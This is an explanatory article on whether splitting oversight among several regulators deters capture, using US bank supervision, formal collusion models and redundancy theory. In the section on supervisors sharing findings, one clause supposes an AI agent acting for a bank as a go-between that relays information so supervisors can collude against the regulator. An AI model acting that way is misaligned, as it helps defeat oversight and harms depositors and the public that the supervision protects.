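# Splitting oversight among several regulators to deter capture

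## What regulatory capture is and how oversight can be divided

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the firm or industry it oversees instead of the public. The regulator may be a bank examiner, a drug agency or an outside auditor. The firm may win it over with bribes, favors, the prospect of a later job, or persuasion. One proposed defense is to divide oversight among several bodies, on the reasoning that three regulators are harder to win over than one. Whether this is true depends on what each body may do alone and whether the firm can pick among them.

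Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more strictly than most people who complain of it. Their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, is a lasting shift in regulation "away from the public interest and toward the interests of the regulated industry" that the industry itself has deliberately brought about, so one lax inspection does not qualify. The public interest is hard to define, and Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, proposes judging it by the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. By that standard, an agency that is lenient with banks because the law requires it is not captured. Carpenter also treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong.

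An invented case shows how capture can work between one examiner and one bank. The examiner finds that a property developer will probably never repay $30 million in loans from the bank. If she reports this, the bank will have to raise capital and pay higher fees, at a total cost of $2 million. If she leaves it out, she runs a small risk that somebody will discover the omission and end her career. She would accept that risk for $50,000 but not for less. Any benefit worth between $50,000 and $2 million therefore leaves both sides better off than an honest report would. The bank lets her know that a well-paid post in its risk department will open next year, and her report describes the loans as sound. Others bear the loss, chiefly the fund that insures the bank's deposits.

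A hidden deal of this kind is called a side contract. An overseer (any body or person that checks a firm) conceals or softens a finding in return for a benefit. No court would enforce the deal, and the parties may never say it aloud. An obvious remedy is to reward honest reporting. Pay and rules are collusion-proof when the overseer gains at least as much by reporting honestly as by taking the deal, and formal models of collusion show what that costs.

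Capture can occur without a side contract. An examiner who has spent years in the same bank may come to see its loans as its managers do, and may soften the report in good faith. This affects whether extra overseers help, because a bank must bribe each new examiner separately but can easily repeat a persuasive argument to all of them.

Carpenter and Moss warn that people diagnose capture far more often than they demonstrate it. Their best example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission the act had created could be made "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of early capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records an interested observer's prediction and contains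 no direct evidence of how the commission behaved. They also criticize later economic work. W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a federal standard on cotton dust once they had complied with it, and inferred that they valued the standard as a barrier to new competitors. Inertia or public support for the rule would have left it just as stable. Lenient treatment is therefore weak evidence of capture by itself. Cases where the overseers change while the firm stays much the same provide stronger evidence.

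### Five arrangements

Legislators can assign each overseer a different aspect of the same firm to check. A large US bank, for instance, answers to one agency for its soundness and to another, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for its treatment of customers. When tasks are split this way, a side contract with one overseer hides only what that overseer checks. But if only the soundness examiner opens the loan files, adding a consumer examiner won't expose the developer's bad loans unless the two share their findings and the consumer examiner's findings offer clues about the loans.

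Under overlapping jurisdiction, two or more regulators oversee the same conduct, so a second examiner may review the same loan file. The Congressional Research Service, in *Introduction to Financial Services*, suggests that overlap could reduce blind spots and groupthink, which would help protect against persuasion as well as bribery. Overlap is also expensive. Banking Dive, a trade publication, quotes Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, complaining that more than 100 regulators are in the bank's building every day.

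With rotation, overseers take turns examining the same firm, on a schedule the firm does not set. An examiner who hides a finding knows that the next one may uncover it. The length of the wait depends on the examination cycle. In September 2026 the federal bank agencies raised the size limit for an 18-month cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion in assets for well-managed, well-capitalized banks, according to Newsroom America. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* that as many as 188 more banks may qualify. Where two supervisors alternate on that cycle, each returns only every three years. That leaves less time for close relationships to form, but a hidden loss also has 18 months to grow before a different supervisor examines the bank.

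Some systems let a firm choose its supervisor, the overseer that examines it individually, as distinct from one that writes rules for all firms. This allows forum shopping, which is choosing the overseer the firm expects to be most lenient. Regulatory arbitrage is the broader practice of arranging a business so that it falls under lighter rules or a more lenient supervisor, for example by moving risky loans into a subsidiary that answers to a different agency. Complaints about both are old. *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende 2014) quotes Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, saying in 1974 that regulatory agencies "are sometimes played off against one another".

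Michael Hsu, a former acting head of a federal bank regulator, said at a 2025 event covered by Banking Dive that competition among regulators is healthy and that smaller banks like having a choice of regulator. Karen Petrou, a financial policy analyst, told the same publication that attempts to merge the agencies fail because banks are comfortable with regulators who are to some degree captive and do not want to lose their opportunities for arbitrage. A bank's change of supervisor does not by itself show which of them is right in that case, because banks also switch to save on fees or to find a supervisor who understands their business.

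Oversight can be divided into layers, with a central body over local ones. The Federal Reserve has regional Reserve Banks in large cities and a Board of Governors in Washington. In October 2026, it was regrouping its bank supervision into five regions that follow state lines, according to *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026). A central body can correct a local examiner who has grown too close to a bank, but only if it learns of the problem. Its staff won't learn of it if they read only the local reports and the examiner has left out the developer's loans.

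In their pure forms the five arrangements distribute power as follows.

| Arrangement | Who can approve | Who can punish | The firm's say in who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split tasks | Each overseer, for its own aspect | Each overseer, for its own aspect | None, unless the firm can move an activity across the boundary |
| Overlapping jurisdiction | All together or any one, depending on the law | Usually each one alone | None |
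| Rotation | The overseer whose turn it is | The overseer whose turn it is, including for what an earlier one missed | None |
| Choice of supervisor | The chosen overseer | The chosen overseer | The firm chooses, and may be able to switch later |
| Layers | The local overseer, unless the center overrules it | Either level; the center can also discipline the local overseer | None, apart from where the firm sets up |

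### Consent of all and consent of any

Suppose the invented bank now faces two examiners and still wants its bad loans to pass without comment. Under consent of all, it needs approval from both, so it has to arrange two side contracts and keep both secret. Under consent of any, it needs only one approval and can look for whichever examiner is easier to win over. Adding overseers therefore makes capture harder under consent of all and easier under consent of any, by an amount that depends on how likely each overseer is to give way.

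The reverse holds for punishment. If each overseer can open a case alone, the firm needs all of them to stay silent, which amounts to consent of all. If the overseers must agree before anybody acts, the firm needs only one friendly overseer to block the case, which amounts to consent of any. Legislators might well require agencies to act jointly for the sake of coordination, but such a rule can make protection cheaper to buy.

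Choice of supervisor is the clearest case of consent of any, since the bank needs only one supervisor's approval. Rotation is closer to consent of all, spread over time, because the bank has to satisfy each successive examiner for as long as the bad loans stay on its books. When tasks are split, only one person may be in a position to report a particular finding, even though the bank needs a clean result from every overseer, as under consent of all. With layers, much depends on appeals. If the center can reopen whatever a local examiner has cleared, the bank must satisfy both levels. If the bank can appeal a local refusal and the center's approval is final, it only has to win over the center.

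Requiring every overseer's consent gives each one a veto, which an overcautious official can use to stop harmless projects and a corrupt one can sell. The protection against capture also depends on the overseers deciding separately. If a single minister can dismiss them all, or a single misleading argument convinces them all, the firm in effect has to deal with only one overseer.

### Bank supervision in the United States

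Most of the evidence on divided oversight comes from US banks. A bank's charter, which is its license, determines who supervises it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury Department, charters and supervises national banks. State banking departments charter state banks and supervise them together with a federal agency: the Federal Reserve for banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for those that have not. Congress created the federal agencies one at a time and without an overall design, largely in response to crises, on top of state supervision that dates from the early 19th century. Rezende notes that a bank can switch between a national and a state charter without the approval of the authority it is leaving, although the authority it applies to should turn away unsafe banks and those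 facing serious enforcement action. The OCC and state departments have a financial reason to attract banks because they charge the banks they supervise. Fees from national banks fund almost all of the OCC's budget. State banks pay their state department, but the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge them nothing for supervision, so a state charter is generally cheaper. In December 2026 the OCC announced a 25 percent cut in its rates for 2027. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Cuts Assessment Rates by 25 Percent for 2027* (2026), the agency cited efficiencies and a growing surplus, and said the cut supports its efforts to encourage new entrants to the federal banking system.

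Examiners sum up a bank's condition in a CAMELS rating, a confidential score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They score capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk separately, and also give the bank an overall score. The overall score affects how often the bank is examined, what it pays and what supervisory action it faces. The OCC's *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure* adds a surcharge of 50 percent for banks rated 3 and 100 percent for those rated 4 or 5. According to Rezende, a 3 usually brings informal action from the supervisor and a 4 or 5 brings formal action, so a bank on the edge between 2 and 3 has good reason to want a finding softened. Because the scores are confidential, outsiders would have difficulty noticing if that happened. Supervisors are supposed to apply the same standards, but the joint council that promotes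 this, the FFIEC, cannot compel them to. When it finished its first comprehensive revision of CAMELS in 30 years on December 4, 2026, it could only recommend that its members adopt it (FFIEC, 2026). Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026) reports that OCC examiners will keep using the older version until the OCC completes its own process. If other agencies move sooner, similar banks could for a time be scored under different criteria, depending on their charters.

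A single state bank can therefore be subject to several of the five arrangements at once. Its state and federal supervisors have overlapping jurisdiction, they often take turns examining it, and it can apply to leave them both for the OCC. Counting its regulators is a poor way to judge how hard they would be to capture. That judgment requires separate evidence on each arrangement, to show which ones make capture harder and which make it easier.

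## Formal models in which each supervisor holds part of the information

In economists' formal models, splitting oversight helps because each supervisor knows less. A supervisor who holds only part of the evidence about a firm cannot tell how much her silence is worth to it. She therefore asks the firm for less, so a smaller reward for honesty is enough to outbid it.

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, set out the argument on which later work builds. They assume that all regulators are willing to enter a side contract if they gain from it. They find that splitting tasks and the means of monitoring among several such regulators can leave each with less room for wasteful deals, which makes it easier to keep them honest and raises social welfare. The result requires each regulator to make only "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever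 its hidden characteristics. Under that condition, the result holds even if the firm's preferences or the order of moves change.

Boyer and Ponce (2012), in *Regulatory capture and banking supervision reform*, applied the idea to banks and concluded that where banks may capture supervisors, society does better to split supervisory powers. Governments were concentrating those powers at the time. Boyer (2013), in *Supervision architecture and regulatory capture*, a presentation at the European Central Bank (ECB), cites the new powers of the Bank of England, the Federal Reserve and the ECB as examples. An earlier version of the 2012 paper, *Central banks, regulatory capture and banking supervision reform* (2010), proposed that the central bank watch for risks to the financial system as a whole (macroprudential supervision) and that another body examine the soundness of individual banks (microprudential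 supervision).

### Why a safe bank pays for silence

The model has a committee that writes the rules and wants only what is best for society. Reporting to it are one or two supervisors, who oversee a banker who knows exactly how risky the bank is. The committee controls k, the capital the banker puts at risk, which in this model also measures the bank's size. It also controls π, the bank's profit, through taxes, fees and limits on what the bank may do. Each unit of k costs the banker r, the bank's riskiness. The banker keeps B = π − rk and refuses any terms that would make B negative.

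A bank's riskiness r is a fixed minimum plus two hidden components, one microprudential and one macroprudential. Each component independently adds either nothing, with probability α, or an amount Δr, with probability 1 − α. A bank is therefore of the safest kind (both components low) with probability α², of middle risk (one low and one high) with probability 2α(1 − α), and of the riskiest kind (both high) with probability (1 − α)².

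A safe bank in this model pays to hide that it is safe. The reason is easiest to see in the single-component version by De Chiara, Livio and Ponce (2016), in *Flexible and Mandatory Banking Supervision*. Suppose that capital costs a safe bank 1 per unit and a risky bank 2. If the committee wants a risky bank to operate with 10 units, it must allow that bank a profit of 20 to cover its costs. A safe bank can claim to be risky, collect the same 20 and bear costs of only 10. As long as the committee cannot tell the two apart, it has to leave the safe bank a surplus of 10, which economists call an information rent, to keep it from posing as risky. The rent vanishes once a supervisor proves that the bank is safe, because the committee can then set the bank's profit equal to its costs. The safe banker would therefore pay up to 10 to keep that proof out of the report.

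The committee has another way to hold the rent down. If it allows a supposedly risky bank only 6 units of capital, the rent falls to 6, but customers get a smaller bank than would suit them. The committee weighs these losses with a measure of social welfare:

W = Ψ(k) − (1 + λ)rk − λB − λS

Here Ψ(k) is what customers gain from a bank of size k, S is the supervisors' pay, and λ is the extra cost to society of raising one unit of public money. Each unit of rent or pay costs society only λ, because the banker or supervisor benefits from the unit itself.

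Unlike the bank with the developer's loans, which hid bad news, the bank in this model hides good news, because the committee treats silence differently. In the loan case, the people in charge take silence as a clean result. In the model, the committee treats a bank without proof of safety as one that may be risky. A bank of the riskiest kind breaks even whether or not anyone proves its type, so it has no reason to bribe anyone. The closest everyday parallel is a power company that hides its low costs so that the regulator keeps allowing high prices.

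### What honest reports cost

A "finding" is proof that one of the two components is low. Each check turns up conclusive evidence with probability ε, so the chance of a finding on any one component is αε. Supervisors can withhold a finding but cannot forge one. The committee must set pay so that supervisors never gain by withholding.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B₀ | Rent of the safest kind of bank when the committee has no findings |
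| B₁ | Rent of the safest kind of bank when the committee has one finding |
| B̂₀ | Rent of a middle-risk bank when the committee has no findings |
| w₀, w₁, w₂ | A supervisor's pay for reporting no findings, one or two |
| τ | The part of each unit the bank spends on a bribe that benefits the supervisor, between 0 and 1 |

De Chiara and colleagues explain that τ is below 1 because bribes are often gifts or favors, which are worth less to the supervisor than they cost the bank. They expect τ to be lower in countries with effective courts and watchful media.

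Two other rents are zero. With two findings, the committee knows that the bank is of the safest kind and leaves it no rent. With one finding, a middle-risk bank also gets no rent, because the finding rules out any riskier kind.

One supervisor who makes both checks reports honestly if her pay meets three conditions:

- w₂ − w₁ ≥ τB₁
- w₂ − w₀ ≥ τB₀
- w₁ − w₀ ≥ τ · min{B₀ − B₁, B̂₀}

The first two apply when she has two findings and so knows that the bank is of the safest kind. The bank would pay her at most B₁ to withhold one finding and B₀ to withhold both, because its rent would rise from zero to those amounts. The third applies when she has one finding and cannot tell what the other component is like. Her silence raises the bank's rent from B₁ to B₀ if that component is low, and from zero to B̂₀ if it is high. To make an offer that either kind of bank would accept, she can ask only for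 the smaller of these two increases.

With two supervisors who make one check each, a single condition applies to both of them:

- w₁ − w₀ ≥ τ · min{B̂₀, B₀ − B₁, B₁}

The new term, B₁, covers the case where the other supervisor also has a finding and reports it. The committee then has one finding even if she stays silent, so her silence is worth only B₁ to the bank. She does not know whether this is the case, so a safe offer has to allow for it. Boyer summarizes the result by saying that partial information reduces the stake in capture.

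For example, suppose that B₀ = 10, B₁ = 4, B̂₀ = 7, τ = 0.5 and w₀ = 0, and that the rents are the same under both arrangements. The committee must pay a single supervisor 0.5 × min{6, 7} = 3 for one finding and 5 for two, which satisfies both conditions on w₂. It must pay two separate supervisors only 0.5 × min{7, 6, 4} = 2 each, so it pays 2 in total when one has a finding and 4 when both do.

Two supervisors never cost more than one under these conditions. If m is the smallest of the three amounts in the last condition, each separate supervisor earns τm for a finding. A single supervisor must get at least τm for one finding and at least τB₁ more for two, for a total of at least 2τm. In the general result, Boyer likewise claims only that the expected gain in social welfare from using two supervisors is "at least equal to zero".

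The example overstates the benefit of splitting supervision, because the model does not allow a B̂₀ as high as 7 when B₀ is 10. A middle-risk bank earns its rent by posing as the riskiest kind. The safest bank can earn that amount plus a second amount from posing as a middle-risk bank. The second amount is at least as large as the first, because the committee lets middle-risk banks grow at least as big as the riskiest ones. B̂₀ therefore cannot exceed half of B₀. If B̂₀ is 4, a single supervisor earns 2 for one finding and 5 for two, while separate supervisors still earn 2 and 4 in total. Splitting then saves money only when there are two findings.

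| B₀ | B₁ | B̂₀ | One supervisor: pay for one finding, for two | Two supervisors: total pay for one finding, for two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 3, 5 | 2, 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 2, 5 | 2, 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.5, 5 | 2.5, 5 |

Splitting supervision has no benefit in the last row. Hiding a finding is worth 5 to the bank whatever else the committee knows, so a supervisor loses no bargaining power by being unsure what her colleague has found. Similarly, if nothing the consumer examiner finds changes what the developer's loans would cost the bank, silence about those loans is worth the full $2 million under either arrangement.

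How much the committee saves on average depends on how often both checks succeed. If half of all components are low and a check is conclusive 80 percent of the time, each check produces a finding with probability 0.4. Exactly one check produces a finding in 48 percent of cases, and both do in 16 percent. With the rents in the second row, the committee expects to pay 1.76 to a single supervisor or a total of 1.60 to two supervisors, a saving of about 9 percent. With the rents in the first row, it expects to pay 2.24 to one or a total of 1.60 to two.

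In the full model, the committee also adjusts the rules for banks, since smaller rents mean smaller bribes. Boyer finds that either arrangement leads to tighter limits on the riskiest banks and lower profits for the safer ones than if supervisors never took bribes. Splitting supervision moves the rules for middle-risk banks closer to the ideal and the rules for the riskiest banks further from it.

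### Pay, and the idea of doubled effort

A University of Oxford (2020) law blog post on Fraccaroli's cross-country test of the theory gives a simpler version of the models' claim, that with two supervisors banks "would need to double their effort" to capture them. This is the intuition behind consent of all, but it omits the bonuses on which the models depend. A supervisor in the model earns a bonus for evidence that costs the bank money, so De Chiara and colleagues compare her to a bounty hunter.

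If the committee pays flat salaries instead, a supervisor earns nothing extra for honesty, and neither arrangement is collusion-proof. With the rents in the second row of the table, a single supervisor who has both findings can demand up to 10 from the bank. Two supervisors with one finding each, if they make only safe demands, can ask for no more than 4 each, because a middle-risk bank would refuse to pay more. The bank then gets full silence for 8 instead of 10. Not knowing the other's finding lowers the reward each supervisor needs to be honest, but it also lowers the bribe each can demand, so splitting tasks without rewarding findings could make capture easier.

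Few agencies pay examiners for each finding, but promotion and reputation may provide some of the same incentive, and the wages in the model can represent them. An agency that promotes people who keep relations with banks smooth is in effect setting w₁ below w₀, and splitting its tasks with another agency that does the same would not help.

### If the supervisors talk to each other

The model also keeps the two supervisors apart. Suppose that they share their findings, deal with the bank as one and divide what it pays. Write T₀, T₁ and T₂ for their combined pay when they report no findings, one or two. If they have two, they can sell silence about one of them for up to B₁ or about both for up to B₀. If they have only one, they know that the other check produced nothing, so the possibility that made a lone supervisor cautious has gone. The committee must therefore satisfy:

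- T₂ − T₁ ≥ τB₁
- T₂ − T₀ ≥ τB₀
- T₁ − T₀ ≥ τ · min{B₀ − B₁, B̂₀}

These are the conditions for a single supervisor. In the example, two supervisors who each earn 2 for honest reports can together take a bribe of 10 from the bank, which is worth 5 to them. They will accept it unless the committee raises their total pay from 4 to 5, the amount it would have had to pay one supervisor.

Sharing findings can remove part of the benefit of splitting oversight, even if each supervisor still bargains alone. With the rents in the first row, a supervisor who learns that her colleague found nothing can rule out the case in which her silence is worth only 4. The committee must then pay her 3 for her finding instead of 2. A go-between who deals with both supervisors, whether a lobbyist or an AI agent working for the bank, could pass on the same information.

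The defense against capture conflicts with the need for supervisors with split tasks to share their findings. The model avoids this conflict by having each supervisor report to the committee, which combines the findings. It therefore implies that supervisors should have strong reporting lines to a common body and weak ones to each other. Agencies that send examiners into a bank as a joint team, or that let them read each other's draft reports, give up some protection against capture in return for better examinations.

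The argument also does not apply to overseers who each see the whole bank. When a state banking department and the FDIC take turns examining a state bank, both can open every loan file, so any protection against capture that comes from alternating must have a source other than divided information.

### Bolder demands

The result also depends heavily on Laffont and Martimort's condition about safe offers. With the rents in the second row, a supervisor who has one finding would earn 2 for reporting it. She could ask the bank for 6 instead of the safe 4. A bank of the safest kind will pay if the other supervisor has found nothing, because her silence is then worth exactly 6 to it, and the payment is worth 3 to her. If the bank refuses, she files an honest report and collects her 2, so in the model she loses nothing by asking.

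To rule out this gamble as well, the committee must pay each of the two supervisors 3 for a finding, or 6 in total when both have one. A single supervisor can take the same gamble when she has only one finding, so her pay for one finding rises to 3, but her pay for two stays at 5. With the probabilities used earlier, splitting the tasks is now more expensive, because the committee expects to pay a total of 2.40 to two supervisors and 2.24 to one.

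Whether supervisors would gamble like this depends on what happens if the banker refuses. A banker who refuses an open demand for money can report it, so a supervisor who fears being reported will ask only when she is sure the banker will agree. Hints about a future job are easier to deny. The safe-offer condition therefore seems more reasonable for outright bribery than for the vaguer exchanges of favors that probably make up much of capture.

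These models also simplify by assuming that supervisors have hard evidence. Much of what examiners produce is judgment, such as a view on whether management is competent, and a supervisor can slant a judgment in ways that she cannot slant a document. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) shows that a supervisor is still worth having when nobody can verify her reports, provided that she and the firm do not know all of each other's information when they collude. The result concerns only one supervisor, so it does not show that splitting supervision among several is better.

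### The committee and the cost of a second office

These models depend heavily on an honest committee that chooses the rewards, receives the supervisors' reports and acts on them. If a bank won over the committee, it could have the reward for findings cut to zero, and the number of supervisors would then hardly matter.

A second office also costs money. A VoxEU column that recommends separate supervisors for individual banks and for the system as a whole admits that banks would have to report to two agencies and that the agencies would have to coordinate. It adds that, according to the theoretical models, the benefits would exceed these costs. The models do not support a claim that strong. Boyer lists excessive costs of duplication among the matters still to discuss, and even a small cost can cancel a gain that is "at least equal to zero".

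The example suggests that the gain from splitting supervision is small. The split saves 0.16 in expected pay, but pay is a transfer, so society gains only λ times that amount, or 0.04 if λ is 0.25. A second office uses real resources, and each unit spent on it costs society 1.25. On these figures, the office is worth opening only if it costs less than 0.032, which is under 2 percent of what the committee expected to pay the single supervisor. The gain would be larger if rents were larger, and the committee could also increase it by readjusting its rules for banks. Boyer suggests housing the two functions as separate units within the central bank. That would save money, but the units would share a building and a chief, which makes them more likely to act as one.

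A single supervisor may also understand a bank better. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), an ECB working paper, associates centralized supervision with fewer chances for banks to exploit differences between supervisors and with a smaller information gap. It also suggests that placing supervision inside the central bank helps to protect it from capture, which appears to conflict with Boyer and Ponce's advice. The two positions are compatible if the main threat comes from politicians or local ties, because a central bank's independence helps against both. Boyer acknowledges the point about information but notes that a better-informed supervisor has more to offer a bank that wants to capture it.

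De Chiara and colleagues propose a remedy that needs only one supervisor. The committee lets each bank skip supervision if it accepts terms that only a safe bank would want. A safe banker who sees that the supervisor has proof expects to earn no rent under supervision, so the banker loses nothing by accepting, and accepting reveals that the bank is safe. A risky bank would lose money on those terms, so it stays under supervision. The committee must still promise the supervisor a reward large enough to stop her from colluding, but it never has to pay it. In their version of the model, this works as well as a supervisor who would never take a bribe, so splitting oversight could at best match it.

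If supervisors and bankers can forge evidence together, the scheme still costs less than compulsory supervision but no longer removes the whole cost of capture. It also fails if the two can strike a deal before the supervisor has gathered any evidence. De Chiara and colleagues see this as a reason for the common practice of rotating supervisors among banks.

### Promises that a government cannot keep

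The model so far assumes that the committee keeps its word, even when it would rather not. To hold down rents, the committee threatens to keep banks that claim to be risky smaller than is good for their customers. Once a bank accepts those terms, it has shown that it really is risky, so the restriction serves no further purpose and both sides would gain by relaxing it. But a safe bank that expects the committee to relent has more reason to pose as risky.

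In *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, Martimort (1999) offers governments' tendency to relax regulatory terms later as an explanation for why they have several regulators. In the model, one firm answers to two regulators, one of which moves before the other. Compared with a single regulator, the pair leaves the firm with a smaller information rent but makes the outcome less efficient. The lost efficiency would count against separation if the government could keep any promise, but a government that is likely to give way later may benefit from separation, because two regulators acting separately find it harder to relax the terms. The argument does not require anyone to be corrupt, so separation might be worth having even where bribery is rare.

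Antonio Estache and David Martimort, in the World Bank working paper *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions*, analyze the choice of institutions in terms of the costs of reaching, monitoring and enforcing agreements. The number of regulators would matter little to a government that could write a complete contract, one that told its regulator what to do in every case. Real mandates leave gaps that officials fill at their own discretion, and a firm may try to buy favorable decisions. The VoxEU column makes the same point about bank supervisors, whose mandates cannot cover every contingency, and recommends separate agencies partly for that reason.

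Side contracts also have transaction costs, and a low τ is one of them. Such costs affect legitimate regulatory work too, since two agencies that must agree before changing a rule will be slower to correct a bad one.

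## Theories of overlapping and competing regulators

One argument for having two regulators with access to the same files comes from engineering, where a backup part keeps a machine working after the first part fails.

The political scientist Martin Landau applied this idea to government in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. It describes a passenger flight that landed safely despite a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau disagreed with administrative reformers who wanted to abolish offices that duplicated each other's work. He argued that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" bring "geometric increases in reliability", meaning that each extra part divides the chance of failure by the same factor (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, 2022).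 He also argued that nobody could detect an error in an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

Landau and Chisholm (1988) argue in *The arrogance of optimism* that managers should look for the failures that could wreck a whole program, preferably with independent experts, and add redundancy at those points. A Boeing 747 has three inertial navigation systems for this reason. By the same logic, a government would assign a second examiner to a large bank's loan losses before it duplicated routine paperwork.

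Whether an extra overseer reduces the risk of capture depends on the rule for approval. Suppose that a firm has a 0.2 chance of capturing any one of three overseers, and that success with one does not affect its chances with the others. If all three must approve, the firm has to capture all of them. Its chance of doing so is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, a twenty-fifth of the risk with a single overseer. If approval from any one is enough, the firm fails only if all three resist, which has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Its chance of success is then 0.488, more than double the risk with a single overseer.

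Acquisition Talk contrasts redundant systems with the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed by the failure of one O-ring seal. If a process has 100 steps that each work 99 percent of the time, and every step must work, the process succeeds only 36.6 percent of the time. Under consent of any, where one overseer's approval is sufficient, the failure of a single overseer is likewise enough to make oversight fail.

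Requiring every overseer's consent also blocks more harmless projects. If each of three overseers wrongly refuses a harmless project one time in ten, requiring all three to consent will block 27.1 percent of harmless projects, while requiring only one to consent would block 0.1 percent.

### When the spares fail together

The figure of 0.008 depends on the overseers failing independently. Suppose each still has a 0.2 chance of capture, but 0.05 of that comes from a shared cause, such as a minister who can order all three to leave the firm alone. The chance that the firm captures all three is then about 0.054, nearly seven times as high. Appointing more overseers would barely help, because the risk cannot fall below 0.05.

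Aircraft parts also fail by accident, whereas a firm decides whom to approach and how much to spend. In *Corporations and Regulators*, Albino, Hu and Bar-Yam (2013) model capture as a bargain. If a payment t raises the chance of a favorable decision by Δ, both sides gain when ΔB > t > ΔC, where B is what the decision is worth to the firm and C is what it costs the regulator, mainly through the risk of exposure. Such a payment exists whenever B is larger than C, which they expect to be common because firms can gain billions while a regulator's costs seldom exceed millions. They list widely distributed control among the safeguards against capture.

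In the hypothetical case of the developer's loans, however, distributing control does little by itself. If the bank needs three examiners to stay silent, it can buy their silence for as little as $50,000 each, or $150,000 in all, and avoid a $2 million cost. At that rate, buying silence would cost the bank more than it saves only if there were more than 40 examiners.

The risk of exposure makes a larger difference. Suppose anyone who uncovers one of the deals will uncover them all. With three deals, each examiner runs roughly three times the risk and wants roughly $150,000, for a total of $450,000. The minimum total bribe grows with the square of the number of examiners, so seven would cost $2.45 million, more than the bank stands to gain. Extra overseers therefore deter bribery best when investigating one is likely to expose the others.

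### When overseers leave the work to each other

Overseers can also fail even if the firm never approaches them. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objects that earlier work on redundancy took the behavior of agencies as given. In the model, a political leader decides how many agencies to assign to a task. Each agency then chooses its own policy or effort, and may disagree with the leader's aims. This introduces collective action problems, in which each agency would prefer that another do the work.

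A simple example shows how this can cancel the benefit of a spare. Suppose an examiner who looks at a bank's files always finds the bad loans. Every examiner gains 4 if the loans are found, whoever finds them, and loses 1 by looking. A lone examiner always looks. If there are two, and neither knows what the other will do, the stable outcome is for each to skip the check a quarter of the time, so both skip it 6.25 percent of the time. With three examiners, each skips it half the time, and nobody looks 12.5 percent of the time. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes a similar pattern in legislatures. Bodies with a veto scrutinize bills only some of the time, so they occasionally pass a bill that none of them has examined closely, and the laws can turn out worse than those of a single chamber.

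Agencies can reduce this problem by crediting examiners for their own findings, as the wage conditions in the formal models do. Without such credit, two examiners with overlapping duties may miss bad loans that a lone examiner would have caught, and to an outsider their failure would look much like capture.

### Overlap in law

Whether overlapping agencies can back each other up depends on the legal details. Gersen (2014), in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, examines shared jurisdiction under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 reform of US financial regulation, and distinguishes two schemes. Under "Either-Or Enforcement", either agency can act alone, so a firm that wants to avoid a case must win over both (consent of all). Under "Mother-May-I", one agency needs the other's permission, so the firm needs to win over only one of them (consent of any). An organization chart would show both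 schemes the same way, as two agencies with authority over the same conduct.

Legislators may not have chosen between these schemes with capture in mind. Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* traces redundant agencies to the way Congress divides subjects among its committees. If that is right, there is no particular reason to expect the existing overlap to protect against capture.

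### The price of a favor

In the probabilities above, an overseer is either honest or captured. Economists who study bribery also look at how much a corrupt official can charge. Rose-Ackerman (1978) explored a system in which officials compete to process applications, so that a firm rejected by one can go to another. According to Ryvkin and Serra (2014), she argued that no official would then have much monopoly power. Shleifer and Vishny (1993), whom they quote, conclude that competition among officials who can issue the same permit will "force the equilibrium bribe on each permit down to zero".

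Suppose many firms want a permit, and the most each would pay for it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the total bribe is P, the share of firms willing to pay is 1 − P.

A single corrupt official collects P(1 − P). This is largest when P is 1/2, so half of the firms get the permit.

Now suppose a firm needs permits from two officials, who charge a and b. The first collects a(1 − a − b) and does best by charging a = (1 − b)/2. The same reasoning applies to the second, so in equilibrium both charge 1/3. Each firm then faces a total price of 2/3, and only a third of firms pay. Both officials would earn more if both charged less, but neither takes into account that its high price drives away the other's customers.

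If either official's permit is enough, each can take all the customers by charging slightly less than the other. They undercut each other until the price is zero and every firm gets a permit.

| Officials | Price each charges | Total a firm pays | Share of firms served | Total bribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two, both needed | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Three, all needed | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
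| Two, either sufficient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Burguet, Ganuza and Montalvo (2016), in *The microeconomics of corruption*, report that officials also charge bribes too high to maximize their combined income when firms must visit them one after another. In the example, if the second official sees the first one's price before setting her own, the first charges 1/2 and the second charges 1/4, for a total of 3/4, and only a quarter of firms pay both. A "single window" that issues every permit would lower the total to 1/2, so reformers who want to help honest businesses sometimes recommend it.

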